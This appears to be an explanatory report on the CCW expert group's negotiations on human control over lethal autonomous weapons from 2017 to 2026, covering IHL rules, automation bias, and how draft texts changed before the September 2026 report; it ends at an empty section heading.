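# Human-Machine Interaction in Autonomous Weapons: What the CCW Set Out to Study and What the Evidence Shows

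## The treaty, the weapons and the basic terms

An autonomous weapon, once switched on by a person, finds and attacks targets without anyone choosing each one. Governments discuss such weapons in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty. According to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, they have done so through a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) since 2017. Much of the group's work concerns human-machine interaction, a broad term for everything people decide, set, monitor or stop in a weapon system, from its design to the review after its use. The governments want to settle what a person must still do when a machine can pick the target and fire. Whether people can do it is a separate question that requires evidence more than diplomacy.

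### How the Convention makes rules

The treaty's full name begins *Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Certain Conventional Weapons*. The United Nations treaty register lists 128 states as parties. A short framework contains the general provisions, and five attached protocols set rules for particular weapons: fragments that X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and explosives left behind after a war.

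The CCW was designed so that states could add protocols. The first three date from 1980, and the parties added one on blinding lasers in 1995 and one on explosive remnants of war in 2003. The laser protocol is the closest thing to a precedent for autonomous weapons, because states banned the weapon before anyone had used it. It also shows that a CCW protocol can regulate training as well as weapons. As the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body that promotes the law of armed conflict, explains in its factsheet *1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW)* (2023), armed forces using other laser systems must take all feasible precautions, including training, against blinding people.

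Under Article 8 of the treaty, any party may propose a new protocol. The UN Secretary-General then asks the other parties for their views, and if a majority of them (at least eighteen) want a conference, he convenes one. A review conference, which the parties hold every five years, can also take up a proposal. If the conference adopts the protocol, it enters into force six months after twenty states have consented to it, and it binds only the states that consent. A state joining the CCW has to accept at least two protocols, and many parties have not accepted them all. In July 2023 the treaty had 126 parties, of which 119 had accepted the protocol on undetectable fragments and only 97 the one on explosive remnants.

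The difficult step is adopting a new protocol. Article 8 requires a conference to adopt protocols "in the same manner as this Convention", and in 1980 the delegates adopted the Convention without a vote. They did not vote because they could not agree on how to vote, according to Elvira Rosert's *Majorities, Not Consensus* (2021), a policy brief from IFSH, a peace research institute in Hamburg. At the 2006 review conference, the parties had still "not taken any decision by vote", according to a United Nations summary record, and they continue to decide by consensus. Rosert points out that the UN's lawyers advised in 1995 that the conference was free to choose another procedure, and she proposes a two-thirds majority as a fallback.

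Consensus here means the absence of a formal objection, as Ebo and Prizeman (2026) describe it in *Revisiting consensus in multilateral disarmament negotiations*. This is weaker than unanimity, because a state can let a text through while disliking parts of it. But one formal objection is enough to stop a text, however many states support it. In November 2024, the parties could not formally open their annual meeting and met informally instead, because Russia would confirm the rules of procedure only if the others accepted restrictions on observers, as Varella (2024) reports in *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society*. The consensus rule probably affects wording more often, though less visibly, since drafters can weaken a verb to avoid an objection before anyone raises it.

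Under the consensus practice, a state can block a protocol even though it could simply decline to join it. Its objection mainly prevents other states from making the rule for themselves under the CCW. States presumably object because a rule that most states accept puts pressure on the rest. The other states can still negotiate elsewhere, and they have done so twice after the CCW stalled, producing the treaties that ban anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions. But Ebo and Prizeman credit the consensus practice with keeping a wide range of states in the negotiations, including militarily significant ones. In the talks on autonomous weapons, the participants include governments that doubt any new rules are needed. A treaty without the states whose armies are most likely to field the weapons would be easier to write but would constrain less.

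### What makes a weapon autonomous

The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. After a person switches it on, its sensors collect information from the surroundings, and software compares that information with a "target profile", a general description of the kind of thing to attack. A match triggers the strike. The GGE applies much the same test to what it calls lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), asking whether a system can identify, select and engage a target without an operator intervening in those tasks.

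An officer who launches a munition that circles over a valley until its sensors find an armoured vehicle knows what kind of object it will hit, but not which vehicle, where or when. She also cannot be sure what else will be near the vehicle. Most of the legal argument rests on this uncertainty, which does not depend on artificial intelligence. Landmines create a cruder form of it, because the soldier who lays a mine does not know who will step on it. The CCW's protocol on mines responds partly by limiting where mines can be active and for how long. Anti-personnel mines laid by hand must either destroy and deactivate themselves or lie inside a marked, fenced area that military personnel monitor.

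Machine learning makes the user's position worse if it allows a weapon's functioning to change after activation. The ICRC (2026) argues in a position paper that the user of such a weapon may be unable to understand, predict or explain what it does, and so loses control over its effects. The officer with the circling munition then does not know when or where it will strike, and has only a rough idea of what the software will count as an armoured vehicle.

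Remotely piloted drones differ from autonomous weapons, although news reports often treat them as the same thing. A pilot at a distance watches the video, chooses the target and fires. The distance may affect how well the pilot judges the scene, but the pilot still makes the choice. The same airframe could carry software that selects targets, so a weapon's appearance shows very little about whether a person chooses them. The Turkish outlet A News observes that public information does not always establish how far people were involved in a particular attack.

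Decision-support systems are programs that sift intelligence and propose targets or courses of action, which a person then approves or rejects. The ICRC's *Deciding under algorithms* (2026) describes them as already a full part of current armed conflicts, used mainly in planning, targeting and assessing attacks, before and after force is used. An approved proposal may lead to a strike by an ordinary crewed aircraft, with no autonomous weapon involved.

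With decision support, a person approves or rejects each specific target, whereas an autonomous weapon can strike a specific target that no person has seen. In practice this difference can shrink. An analyst who approves eighty proposed targets in a shift, after glancing at a summary of each, has formally chosen all of them but may have judged very few. SIPRI (2025), the Stockholm peace research institute, compares the two kinds of system and finds that both affect the human role in targeting decisions. Evidence about people who use decision support is therefore relevant to autonomous weapons too, but only where the two raise the same problems.

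### In, on and out of the loop

Military and diplomatic writing often sorts systems by a person's position relative to a "loop" of sensing, deciding and firing. A person is *in the loop* if the system cannot attack until that person approves the particular attack. A person is *on the loop* if they watch the system and it attacks by itself unless they veto the attack. People are *out of the loop* if nobody approves or supervises the individual attack after activation. A weapon with a person on the loop is still autonomous in the sense given above, because it fires if the supervisor does nothing.

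These labels indicate whether a system has a button and what happens when nobody presses it, but they leave out most of what determines whether the button is useful.

An army could truthfully describe an operator as in or on the loop without saying how much time, information or authority that person has. Time is the most obvious omission. A supervisor on the loop may have a few seconds to veto a shot from a gun that shoots down incoming missiles, or an hour to intervene with a slow underwater vehicle. It is harder for outsiders to see what information an operator has. If her screen shows only a red symbol marked "hostile", she has no independent way to check the machine's conclusion, and more time would not help her much. An operator may also lack authority in practice. A junior operator may have the means to stop an attack but know that, because of standing orders or his superiors' expectations,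 he will have to justify stopping it afterwards.

The labels can also mislead if "in" is read as the most control and "out" as the least. A good deal of control takes place before anyone activates the weapon, and the labels don't reflect that or the complexity of the task and environment. Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control* describes a joint ICRC and SIPRI report of June 2020 whose proposed controls include limits on a weapon's parameters of use, such as the type of target. An unsupervised weapon that can attack only ships, in one stretch of empty sea, for ten minutes, may leave its user with a better idea of what will happen than a system whose operator approves every strike in a crowded city at speed. The ICRC (2019) makes the related point, in a working paper for the GGE, that the user's uncertainty grows as the task or environment becomes more complex and as the weapon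 gets more freedom in time and space.

*Operationalising human control* holds, however, that human input at earlier stages, such as limits set in advance, cannot substitute for control during use, and that designers may therefore have to keep some systems at human speed. States disagree about how far each kind of control can be relied on.

### The legal rules and the judgements behind them

International humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, applies to autonomous weapons even without a new protocol. Three of its rules matter most here, and each requires a person to judge something different.

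*Distinction* requires attackers to direct their attacks only at combatants and military objectives, never at civilians or civilian objects. Suppose a patrol sees a man with a rifle at the edge of a village. He may be a fighter, or he may be a farmer guarding his animals. The patrol must judge who he is and what his status is at that moment. A uniform does not always settle the question, because the law also protects soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. In a working paper, the ICRC (2026) warns of the danger that weapons aimed at people would strike those soldiers.

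*Proportionality* applies once the target is lawful. It forbids an attack if the civilian harm the attacker expects would be excessive compared with the military advantage. An army truck full of ammunition is a military objective, but if it stops beside a busy market, a commander has to weigh the value of destroying it against the number of shoppers likely to die. Counting the shoppers is partly a technical matter, but deciding how many deaths would be excessive for one truck is a value judgment. The outcome of this weighing changes if the truck drives on to an empty road.

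*Precautions in attack* is a duty about conduct. According to Brehm's *Targeting people* (2019), an attacker must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose weapons and methods that avoid or at least minimise civilian harm, and be able to suspend or cancel an attack that would turn out disproportionate. For example, if a bus drives on to a bridge that a gun crew is about to shell, the crew has to notice the bus and hold fire. The attacker has to judge whether the facts have changed since the attack was planned, and whether they could reasonably do more to spare civilians.

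All three judgements depend on the circumstances at a particular time. The CCW's mines protocol counts an object as a military objective only if destroying it offers a definite advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". Canada and Israel both declared, on joining the treaty, that a commander's compliance must be assessed on the information available when the commander acted, not on what came to light later. Someone using a rifle judges and fires at nearly the same moment, but the last human judgement about an autonomous weapon may come at activation, and the market may fill with people before the weapon fires.

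The ICRC's position paper argues that these rules presuppose human judgement in a specific context, and that the people who plan, decide on or carry out attacks cannot delegate the legal determination to a machine process. Not every government shares this reading of the law. A commander could reply that she judged the whole operation when she activated the weapon, knowing the area, the hour and the weapon's limits. The ICRC's explainer on autonomous weapons raises the practical question of when a user could be reasonably certain that only lawful targets would trigger the weapon and that civilians would not suffer disproportionate harm. The answer depends partly on the sensors and software and partly on the user.

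### Supervision, training and the division of work

*Automation bias* is the tendency of people who work with automated systems to accept a machine's output without adequate checking, or to miss what the machine does not flag. For example, an operator might fire on an airliner because the display labels it a missile, or an analyst might overlook an ambulance in plain view because the software put no box around it. The second kind of error is easier to forget when designing safeguards, because an approval step catches only errors in what the machine proposes.

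Automation bias is a problem whenever a person must catch a machine's errors, and it raises three practical concerns for the legal debate. The first is whether someone supervising a fast weapon can notice a wrong target, understand why it is wrong and stop the attack in time. If supervisors usually cannot, a treaty that requires a veto could achieve very little.

Training is the remedy people propose most readily. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (2025) recommends guidance and training so that users critically assess what algorithms produce, in both decision support and weapons. *Operationalising human control* calls for users who understand both the weapon and where they use it. Both recommendations are sensible, but they assume that an operator who knows a system can be wrong will check it more carefully under pressure, which is an empirical claim that may or may not hold.

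The remaining concern is how to divide the work between people and machines. Designers can have the machine search for targets and a person decide, have the person assess a target before seeing the machine's output, or let the machine engage missiles and leave anything with a crew aboard to people. Soldiers and engineers call such shared work *human-machine teaming*. The division of work also affects the other two concerns, because an operator who only approves targets gets little practice at finding them unaided, and she needs that skill to tell when the machine has found the wrong one.

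## The question the CCW set itself, 2017 to 2023

The GGE took up human-machine interaction at its first session, in November 2017. SIPRI records that the group's meetings planned for April and August that year did not take place for lack of money. According to Wareham's *Report on Activities* (2018), written for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, Brazil owed most of the unpaid dues, and the November session could go ahead only after Brazil paid.

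The 86 countries that took part disagreed on whether they knew what they were discussing. *In pursuit of the unizonk* (Acheson, 2017), a bulletin from a peace organisation that opposes autonomous weapons, reports China's suggestion that some people were talking about unicorns while others talked about zebras and donkeys. The United States thought it too early to define them. Switzerland proposed examining the quality of human-machine interaction by asking what type of control people need, when and where. This subject probably appealed to states because they could work on it without first agreeing on a definition.

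Even so, China wanted to delete the paragraph on human-machine interaction from the draft report, arguing that a detailed description would prejudge later talks. France wanted to drop its last two sentences or move them to the chair's own summary. Austria, Brazil and Ireland defended the text, though Brazil disliked the phrase "human involvement" elsewhere in the draft because it might prejudge the choice of a term for human control. The chair, Ambassador Amandeep Singh Gill of India, replied that he had been trying to avoid all the terms that states had suggested. "Interaction" is neutral in the same way, since a government can agree to study it without accepting that a person must control each attack.

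According to Digital Watch's *GGE on LAWS finalises report*, the report that states adopted at the end of the week called for further assessment of human-machine interaction in the development, deployment and use of the technology. Wareham describes this as one of three areas of work for 2018, along with characterising the weapons and identifying options for dealing with them, and says states negotiated this section of the report more heavily than any other.

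### Six points of contact

In 2018 the subject got its own agenda item, which combined two different matters, the "human element" when armed forces use lethal force and the ways people and machines interact as states develop, deploy and use the technologies. A delegation could therefore speak at length about engineering and testing without saying who must judge an attack.

Gill also listed the words delegations were using for the human role. The list had four verbs, such as "maintaining" and "ensuring"; six qualifiers, from "meaningful" to "minimum indispensable extent of"; and eight nouns, among them "control", "judgment" and "supervision". They combine into 192 possible phrases. The words matter because a person can supervise a weapon without controlling it, or be responsible for an attack without supervising it.

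His more lasting contribution was a slide showing the points at which people interact with a weapon during its life. According to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts' *Chair's summary of the discussion* (2018) of the April meeting, the first version had four: research and development, testing, deployment and command, and use. Some delegations wanted to add policy decisions before development and assessment after use, and they also discussed adding training to the deployment stage. The CCW Group of Governmental Experts' *Report of the 2018 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2018) includes all three additions and numbers the stages from 0 to 5. A regulator could ask questions like the following about the stages, though the group itself did not attach any.

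| Stage in the 2018 report | What a regulator could ask |
|---|---|
| 0. Political direction before development | Which targets may the weapon attack without an operator choosing them? |
| 1. Research and development | Does the design let an operator see what the weapon is doing and stop it? |
| 2. Testing, evaluation and certification | Do the tests match the places where forces will use it, and which changes require new tests? |
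| 3. Deployment, training, command and control | Who may order its use, and what must that person know about the weapon and the area? |
| 4. Use and abort | Who judges the attack, how long before the strike, and until when can someone call it off? |
| 5. Post-use assessment | Can investigators reconstruct what people decided and what the weapon did? |

An international regulator might not be able to ask all of these questions. According to Gill's slide, national rules could cover every stage, while international or industry rules might be more limited. Design and testing involve military and commercial secrets, and the 2018 report allows for this secrecy when it recommends ethics reviews and sharing experience of certification.

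### A radar-hunting munition from order to inquiry

Suppose an air force wants a munition that circles over an area, searches for radar signals and dives at the source. The government first has to decide whether to have such a weapon and what it may be used for. It could, for example, allow attacks only on the radars of air-defence batteries and rule out any use over towns.

Engineers then build a library of radar signals and decide how closely a signal must match before the munition attacks. The munition may dive at a weather radar if the match is loose, or ignore an enemy radar whose crew has altered the signal if it is strict. Engineers also decide whether to fit a radio link, which costs money and which an enemy could jam. Without that link, an officer cannot call back the munition, so a decision at stage 1 can determine what is possible at stage 4.

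A team can switch on military and civilian radars on a test range and count how often the munition picks the wrong one, and lawyers can review the results. The 2018 report recommends certification procedures for all likely or intended uses, where feasible and appropriate. Even a very good test programme cannot show what will be next to a particular radar on the day of an attack.

The people at stage 3 have to supply that. A headquarters picks the area and the hours, and checks the area against a map of known civilian radars. During training, the operator should learn that the munition detects a signal but nothing about the building or vehicle emitting it. An operator who understands this can refuse a search area where an enemy radar might be parked beside a school.

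She launches at noon, after looking at recent images of the area. At 12:40, the radar's crew drives its truck into a village and switches the radar on again. The signal still matches the library. If she has a working link and can see the village, she may be able to stop the attack. Otherwise, the last human judgement about the attack is the one she made forty minutes earlier about a different place.

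Afterwards, investigators need to know which radar the munition hit and why. The munition has destroyed itself, so they depend on whatever data it transmitted before impact and on records of the settings and orders. If the cause was a poor entry in the signal library, engineers can fix it, but more engineering will not help much if headquarters drew the search area carelessly.

In 2018, states heard about a real weapon with some of these features, an anti-tank artillery system described briefly in the chair's summary annexed to that year's report. The gunners choose only the target area. The warhead releases two munitions, each with heat and radar sensors that can scan a circle 200 metres across. A munition fires if it detects a target and otherwise destroys itself, and nobody can abort the attack after release. The system had been in service for fifteen years and had passed legal reviews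 in two states. The presenter argued that the system's precision gave it a smaller footprint than a traditional explosive warhead.

The same meetings discussed an unmanned system that finds and neutralises naval mines. An operator on a mother ship can abort its mission. The artillery system has no abort function and relies instead on a small search area and, presumably, a short interval between release and impact, neither of which the radar munition has.

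### Does control at the design stage count?

Delegations disagreed from early on about whether decisions made in a laboratory or on a test range count as control over an attack. In 2018, some said that people already exert control during research and development. They said no single point of contact could describe the human role, and warned against treating a "human in the loop" as a "silver bullet". They argued that spreading control over several stages would not dilute responsibility, because accountability applied at every stage.

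This point has some merit, because the engineers who set the radar munition's matching rule probably do more to determine what it hits than the officer who launches it. A treaty that covered only the launch would leave out those engineers.

Other delegations wanted more human control at the time of use. They said in 2018 that people must make the concrete decisions about when and where to use force, that commanders must keep at least an intermittent communication link with the weapon, and that the operator must be able to intervene. The CCW Group of Governmental Experts' *Chair's summary of the discussion of the 2019 Group of Governmental Experts* (2019) reports calls for direct human control both through design and in use, but continued disagreement over whether anyone must supervise a weapon in real time. Several delegations thought that control depended on being able to intervene after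 activation. Others replied that every weapon reaches a point after which nobody can intervene, and some noted that many existing weapons do not allow real-time supervision.

The reply is correct but proves less than it seems to, because much more can change during the hours a radar munition may spend searching than during a shell's flight. A similar view recorded in 2019 was that a human judgement must be reasonably close in time to the attack to remain valid. This seems a better test than whether the weapon has an abort button, although the summary does not define "reasonably close".

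The chair's two summaries from 2018 also differ on whether the weapon itself must be able to apply the law. The April text required weapons to "possess the capability of distinction and proportionality", while the final report required states to demonstrate that a weapon could be *used* in accordance with the law. This bears on the dispute because, if a machine could judge proportionality, thorough testing might be enough to show whether it did so properly. If only people can, someone has to make the judgment using the facts of the particular attack, which the test engineer does not have. By 2019, many delegations were saying that only humans can comply with IHL.

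On that reading, design and testing give people control over the weapon and narrow what the user has to judge, but they do not make the judgement for her. Her decision at launch may be sufficient with a weapon like the artillery system, because the designers have left little time and space for surprises, but it may not be sufficient with the radar munition. Accountability does not make up for insufficient control, because a court can punish a commander for a strike she had no means of preventing.

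### The 2019 principle

The group affirmed ten guiding principles in 2018. In August 2019 it added only one, principle (c), as Article 36 (2019), a British organisation that campaigns on weapons, notes. The August session ran until 3:08 a.m., according to *While a few countries control the CCW, we risk losing control* (Acheson, 2019). The parties to the treaty endorsed all eleven principles that November.

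Under principle (c), human-machine interaction may take various forms and occur at various stages of a weapon's life cycle, and it should ensure that any use of the weapon complies with international law. Digital Watch's *GGE on LAWS issues draft report after second 2019 meeting* paraphrases this part. The rest of the principle, in the text that SIPRI reprints, is that states deciding how much interaction a weapon needs, and of what quality, should consider a range of factors, including the operational context and the characteristics and capabilities of the weapon system as a whole.

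Both sides of the dispute about design could accept this principle. A government that relies on testing can point to the phrase "various stages", and one that wants supervision can point to the operational context. The principle also does not specify whether each factor calls for more supervision or less. Better sensors might justify less supervision, since the weapon makes fewer mistakes, or more, since commanders will be tempted to use it in more difficult places.

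In their 2019 report, states affirmed the importance of the human element but said they still had to clarify the type and degree of human-machine interaction required at different stages of a weapon's life cycle, including elements of control and judgement. The chair's summary for 2019 says the answer depends on the weapon's tasks, its intended targets, how far it can move and where it operates. The summary also describes two ways to write a rule. One would require direct human control and list exceptions. The other would require "meaningful" control, or control with some other adjective, and add specific prohibitions. A government that wanted a weapon without direct control would have to find an exception for it under the first rule. Under the second, it would have to show that the control was meaningful, and governments would soon disagree about what the adjective meant.

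### What states had agreed by 2023

The documents from these years look alike but differ in status. The group adopts the body of each report by consensus, while a chair's summary or paper records what delegations said, or what the chair thinks they might accept. Much of what people quote as the CCW's position on human control comes from these chairs' summaries and papers.

This is especially true of limits on a weapon's use. In 2019, several delegations considered it relevant that users could restrict how long a weapon operates, how far it ranges and which functions run autonomously, but only the chair's summary recorded this view. In 2020 and 2021, the group's chairs tried to assemble common text on such limits, supervision and training from national comments and proposals. States did not adopt the chairs' papers, but the ideas became more orderly. *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous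 Weapon Systems* (2022), from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, identifies three kinds of control that had emerged in the debate: control over the weapon's parameters, over the environment in which forces use it, and through human-machine interaction during use. For the radar munition, the first could mean a thirty-minute search for one type of radar, the second a search area far from any town, and the third a radio link and an operator with authority to use it.

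At the 2022 session, eleven states, including Argentina and the Philippines, submitted a draft protocol, and six others, including the United States and the United Kingdom, submitted a paper on principles and good practices. The CCW Group of Governmental Experts' *Report of the 2022 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2022) lists both documents in an annex. In its agreed conclusions, the group recalled that a state is responsible for its wrongful acts, including those involving autonomous weapons, and that the people who plan and conduct attacks must comply with IHL. The conclusions contain nothing specific about supervision, training or limits on use.

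The CCW Group of Governmental Experts (2023) met for a week in March and another in May 2023, under Ambassador Flávio Soares Damico of Brazil, and adopted a more concrete report than before. The report says that states should, when necessary, limit the types of targets a weapon can engage and the duration, geographical scope and scale of its operation, and give human operators appropriate training and instructions. Such limits had already appeared in chairs' papers and national proposals, but now they were in a consensus text, and the drafts of 2024 to 2026 built on them. However, "when necessary" leaves each government to decide when it must act, and "should" is weaker than "must". The report also suggests no numerical limits on duration or area.

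The group agreed on less about supervision. The 2018 report states that humans must retain responsibility for the use of force, and that this "could extend to intervention in the operation of a weapon" if compliance with the law requires it, but only "to the extent possible or feasible". A government whose weapon moves too fast for anyone to intervene could accept that sentence without changing anything. Mary Cummings of Duke University, one of the experts who addressed the group that year, pointed out that people take time to perceive a situation and act on it. Because of that delay, she expected autonomous weapons to discriminate far better than people once engineers had solved the existing problems of computer perception.

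States found training easier to agree on. In 2018 they agreed that governments should make the necessary investments in people and training, five years before the call for appropriate training and instructions. Neither text indicates what operators should learn. Another of the experts, Anthony Gillespie of University College London, said that operators need to know the limits of the automated system under their command and to trust it. He may be right on both counts, but an instructor would have to teach the two together without letting operators' trust lead them to disregard the limits.

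The agreed texts hardly mentioned the division of work between people and machines. According to the chairs' summaries, delegations wanted to offset the weaknesses of one with the strengths of the other, and some suggested in 2019 that autonomous functions should free people for decisions where they are essential or more capable. To apply this, states would need to know which tasks each does better, and experts gave them conflicting advice in 2018. Viacheslav Pshikhopov, who directed a Russian robotics institute, said that human error caused ten per cent of losses of unmanned systems, and cited an American example in which software identified moving objects with fewer errors than people did. Gautam Shroff, chief scientist at Tata Consultancy Services, warned that otherwise accurate deep-learning systems make glaring errors with high confidence.

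## What states agreed and removed in 2026

After the 2023 report, the treaty's parties gave the group three years to write something closer to a legal text. The group had to agree on "elements of an instrument" without deciding whether the instrument would be binding. Ambassador Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands chaired the work. According to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of a September 2026 preparatory meeting, he told delegates that the group had met formally for thirty days. The group worked from a "rolling text" that he had drafted from states' proposals in 2024 and kept revising.

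By 2025, the draft's phrase for the human role was "context-appropriate human judgement and control". In den Bosch asked delegations whether using the phrase meant accepting indirect human control, for instance control exercised before the system selects a target. He also asked which factors should determine how much control a weapon needs and when. He then circulated a background paper on the phrase for discussion between sessions, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*.

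His question about indirect control reopened the dispute of 2018 and 2019 over whether decisions made well before an attack count as control over it. If they do, headquarters controls the radar-hunting munition by setting its search area, and nobody has to monitor its flight. The phrase "context-appropriate" allows the answer to differ between a missile-defence gun and a munition that searches for hours. Two governments can also reach different answers about the same weapon, because the phrase does not specify who decides what the context requires.

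### The draft of December 2025

The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (18 December 2025) sets out what the group had provisionally accepted, though nothing was agreed until everything was. It applies the group's usual test for LAWS and specifies that a weapon still counts as a LAWS if an operator has set the target's parameters. Without that provision, a government could argue that its weapon only carries out a person's choice, since somebody always sets the parameters.

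On supervision, the draft begins with a general requirement. Human judgement and control "is needed" so that the use and effects of the weapons comply with international law, and states "should" ensure it through measures that include the following:

- Forces operate the weapon under a responsible chain of command, in which a human assesses the legal obligations and gives due regard to ethical considerations.
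- The people responsible can adequately anticipate and control the effects, partly by limiting the types of targets, the duration, the area and the number of engagements the weapon may undertake autonomously.
- The weapon cannot significantly change its mission parameters without human intervention, for example by learning during the mission.
- People can deactivate the weapon in time, "and/or" it can destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself.
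- The weapon operates only within a defined perimeter and against "military objects".

The ban on changing mission parameters and the provision on deactivation go further than the limits states had accepted in 2023. Under them, the radar munition's software could not widen its own search area or loosen its matching rule in flight. But because the wording is "and/or", a munition without a radio link could comply by destroying itself when its fuel runs low, even though the officer who launched it could not call it back if the enemy's truck drove into a village. The draft therefore does not require anyone to watch an attack and be able to stop it, and it gives no figures for duration, area or number of engagements.

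The draft is more specific about training than the 2023 report. Under the draft, states should train personnel to understand the capabilities and limitations of the autonomous functions in the circumstances where they expect to use them, and the training should reach the chain of command as well as the operators. The draft does not call for testing whether people have learned this or for practice in intervening, so an army could probably comply with classroom instruction alone.

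The clauses on interaction are shorter. States should provide "understandable human-machine interfaces" and take measures to prevent and mitigate automation bias "as much as possible", but the draft gives no example of such a measure. The interface clause is in the part on accountability and is meant to promote human responsibility and reduce unintended engagements. An understandable interface could still show the operator only the machine's conclusion. The draft does not address how much time an operator needs. It reserves the legal assessment and significant changes to the mission for people, but does not otherwise specify how people and machines should divide the work.

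The December draft also covered the work of engineers and manufacturers. Its prohibitions and measures "must be taken into account in the design, development, and use" of the weapons. States should test the weapons, including through realistic simulations, and review any modification that significantly affects how the weapons find and attack targets. Under a separate paragraph, states "shall refrain" from manufacturing, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring weapons that nobody could use lawfully, with a narrow exception for training and countermeasures.

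### What changed by July

UNODA (2026) lists another rolling text, dated 5 June 2026, and a draft final report that the secretariat circulated on 7 July. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) describes the July draft paragraph by paragraph. The draft still contained a requirement for human judgement and control, with four specific measures under it. The ICRC urged states to keep that level of detail.

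The July draft also required predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability in how the weapons operate, none of which the December draft had mentioned by name. At the September session, a speaker from Nottingham University defined predictability as being able to anticipate a system's behaviour under foreseeable conditions, and reliability as the probability that it functions correctly. She defined traceability as recording a system's inputs, outputs and behaviour so that investigators can reconstruct them, and explainability as being able to understand them.

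The ICRC read this requirement together with the draft's ban on using a weapon whose effects its users cannot anticipate and limit as IHL requires. In its view, the two provisions put into practice IHL's existing prohibition on indiscriminate weapons and attacks. An officer who cannot predict what the munition will do has little basis for saying she has limited its effects. The July draft also called for testing in realistic and variable environments, which can show how predictable a weapon is.

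The draft no longer restricted targets to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, warships and military radars, and the ICRC objected to the removal. Other objects become military objectives only through their use. For example, a civilian bus is a lawful target while it carries troops but is protected again once it returns to its ordinary route. An autonomous weapon may strike after the bus has regained its protection, a risk that is lower for targets that are military by nature. The ICRC cited the December draft as one source for the restriction, although the phrase there was only "military objects". It also asked for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, which the July draft did not include.

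### The final week in Geneva

The group's last session opened on 31 August. The account below of the adopted report, CCW/GGE.1/2026/3, is based on participants' statements and the United Nations' transcripts of the formal meetings, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), not on the report's own wording. The UN produces these transcripts with speech-recognition software and does not treat them as official records.

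On Thursday 3 September, in den Bosch presented a revised draft without the paragraph on manufacturing and transfer. He explained that some delegations rejected "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" risked weakening states' existing obligations. He could find no verb that suited a text whose legal status was undecided, so he removed the whole paragraph and suggested that states might return to it in negotiations. Austria, Brazil, Cuba, New Zealand and Germany were among those that regretted the deletion.

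Other changes drew objections that afternoon. The revised paragraph on exercising human judgement now included the words "as feasible". According to the United Nations transcript, Sri Lanka argued that this turned a legal duty into an operational preference, and that in intense fighting a military could call supervision unfeasible. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots feared that governments would treat the control measures as a list to choose from. Chile regretted that the draft no longer mentioned explainability, though it kept predictability, reliability and traceability. Still, most delegations were ready to accept the draft. Norway called it a "razor-thin landing zone" and warned that it could not support a much weaker text.

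The document became weaker on Friday, the last day of the talks. American and Russian diplomats spent nearly fifteen hours revising it, with the cameras off and civil society observers told to leave, according to *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards*, the Indian news agency IANS's summary of a *Washington Post* report. The *Post* relied on three people familiar with the talks and on documents it had reviewed. Neither government responded to its questions.

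Other participants broadly support this account. The advocacy organisation Human Rights Watch names Russia and the United States among the states that insisted on weakening widely supported provisions. Austria told the preparatory meeting, without naming anyone, that a few delegations had brought changes at the last minute, some of them fundamental. Russia and the United States had disagreed on Thursday, when Russia asked the chair to restore a statement that the law of armed conflict applies "regardless of the technology used" and the United States objected that some rules, such as those on mines, depend on the technology.

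The group adopted its report by consensus. Human Rights Watch dates the adoption to the early hours of 5 September, while in den Bosch dates it to 4 September. Both may be right, since he had proposed on Friday the 4th that delegates "stop the clock" and carry on.

The table compares the December draft with what delegates and observers reported in September.

| Subject | Draft of 18 December 2025 | September 2026 |
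|---|---|---|
| Human role | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | "Control and human judgement" |
| Law to comply with | International law, in particular IHL | Only IHL, according to Human Rights Watch; "international law applicable in armed conflict", according to the chair |
| Ethics | Due regard for ethical considerations | Removed |
| Design and development | States must take the prohibitions and measures into account | References removed |
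| Manufacture and transfer of unlawful weapons | States "shall refrain" | Paragraph removed on 3 September |
| Predictability, reliability, traceability, explainability | Not mentioned; required by July | Removed |
| Changes to mission parameters | No significant change without a person | Measure kept in the last draft; "material" became the standard term on 3 September |
| Automation bias | Prevent and mitigate as much as possible | Still in the draft of 3 September |

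### "Control and human judgement"

The new phrase contains nearly the same words in a different order. Most readers will take "human" to describe both nouns in "human judgement and control". In the new phrase, "control and human judgement", "human" describes only the judgement, so a government could argue that a geographical limit in the software, or another machine that monitors the weapon, provides the control. Human Rights Watch (2026) recommended during the session that states attach "human" to both words. The speaker from Nottingham pointed out that the revised draft had also dropped "human" from one reference to the chain of command, though another passage kept it.

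The change may not matter. Stop Killer Robots thought that the revised draft, despite the new word order, still recognised control as something humans exercise. A person also has to set the software's geographical limit. But in another United Nations transcript, one delegation argued that the concept of human control was necessary for determining who is legally responsible if an attack violates the law. If control lies partly in software, a commander can more easily deny responsibility for a failure.

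Türkiye put a narrower reading on the record before adoption. It said, according to the United Nations transcript of the final day, that references to control and human judgement set no legal standard beyond existing IHL and do not require constant, direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use. It added that the measure on mission parameters still allows a weapon to act autonomously within parameters that a person has authorised, including for navigation and self-protection. This interpretation does not bind other governments, but it shows that a state could accept the phrase while changing little.

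The loss of "context-appropriate" probably matters less, because the idea that control varies with circumstances seems to have survived, though less explicitly. The paragraph that followed the general requirement on 3 September covered factors that affect human judgement, and Sri Lanka assumed that these included the operational context when it objected to "as feasible".

### Which weapons the elements cover

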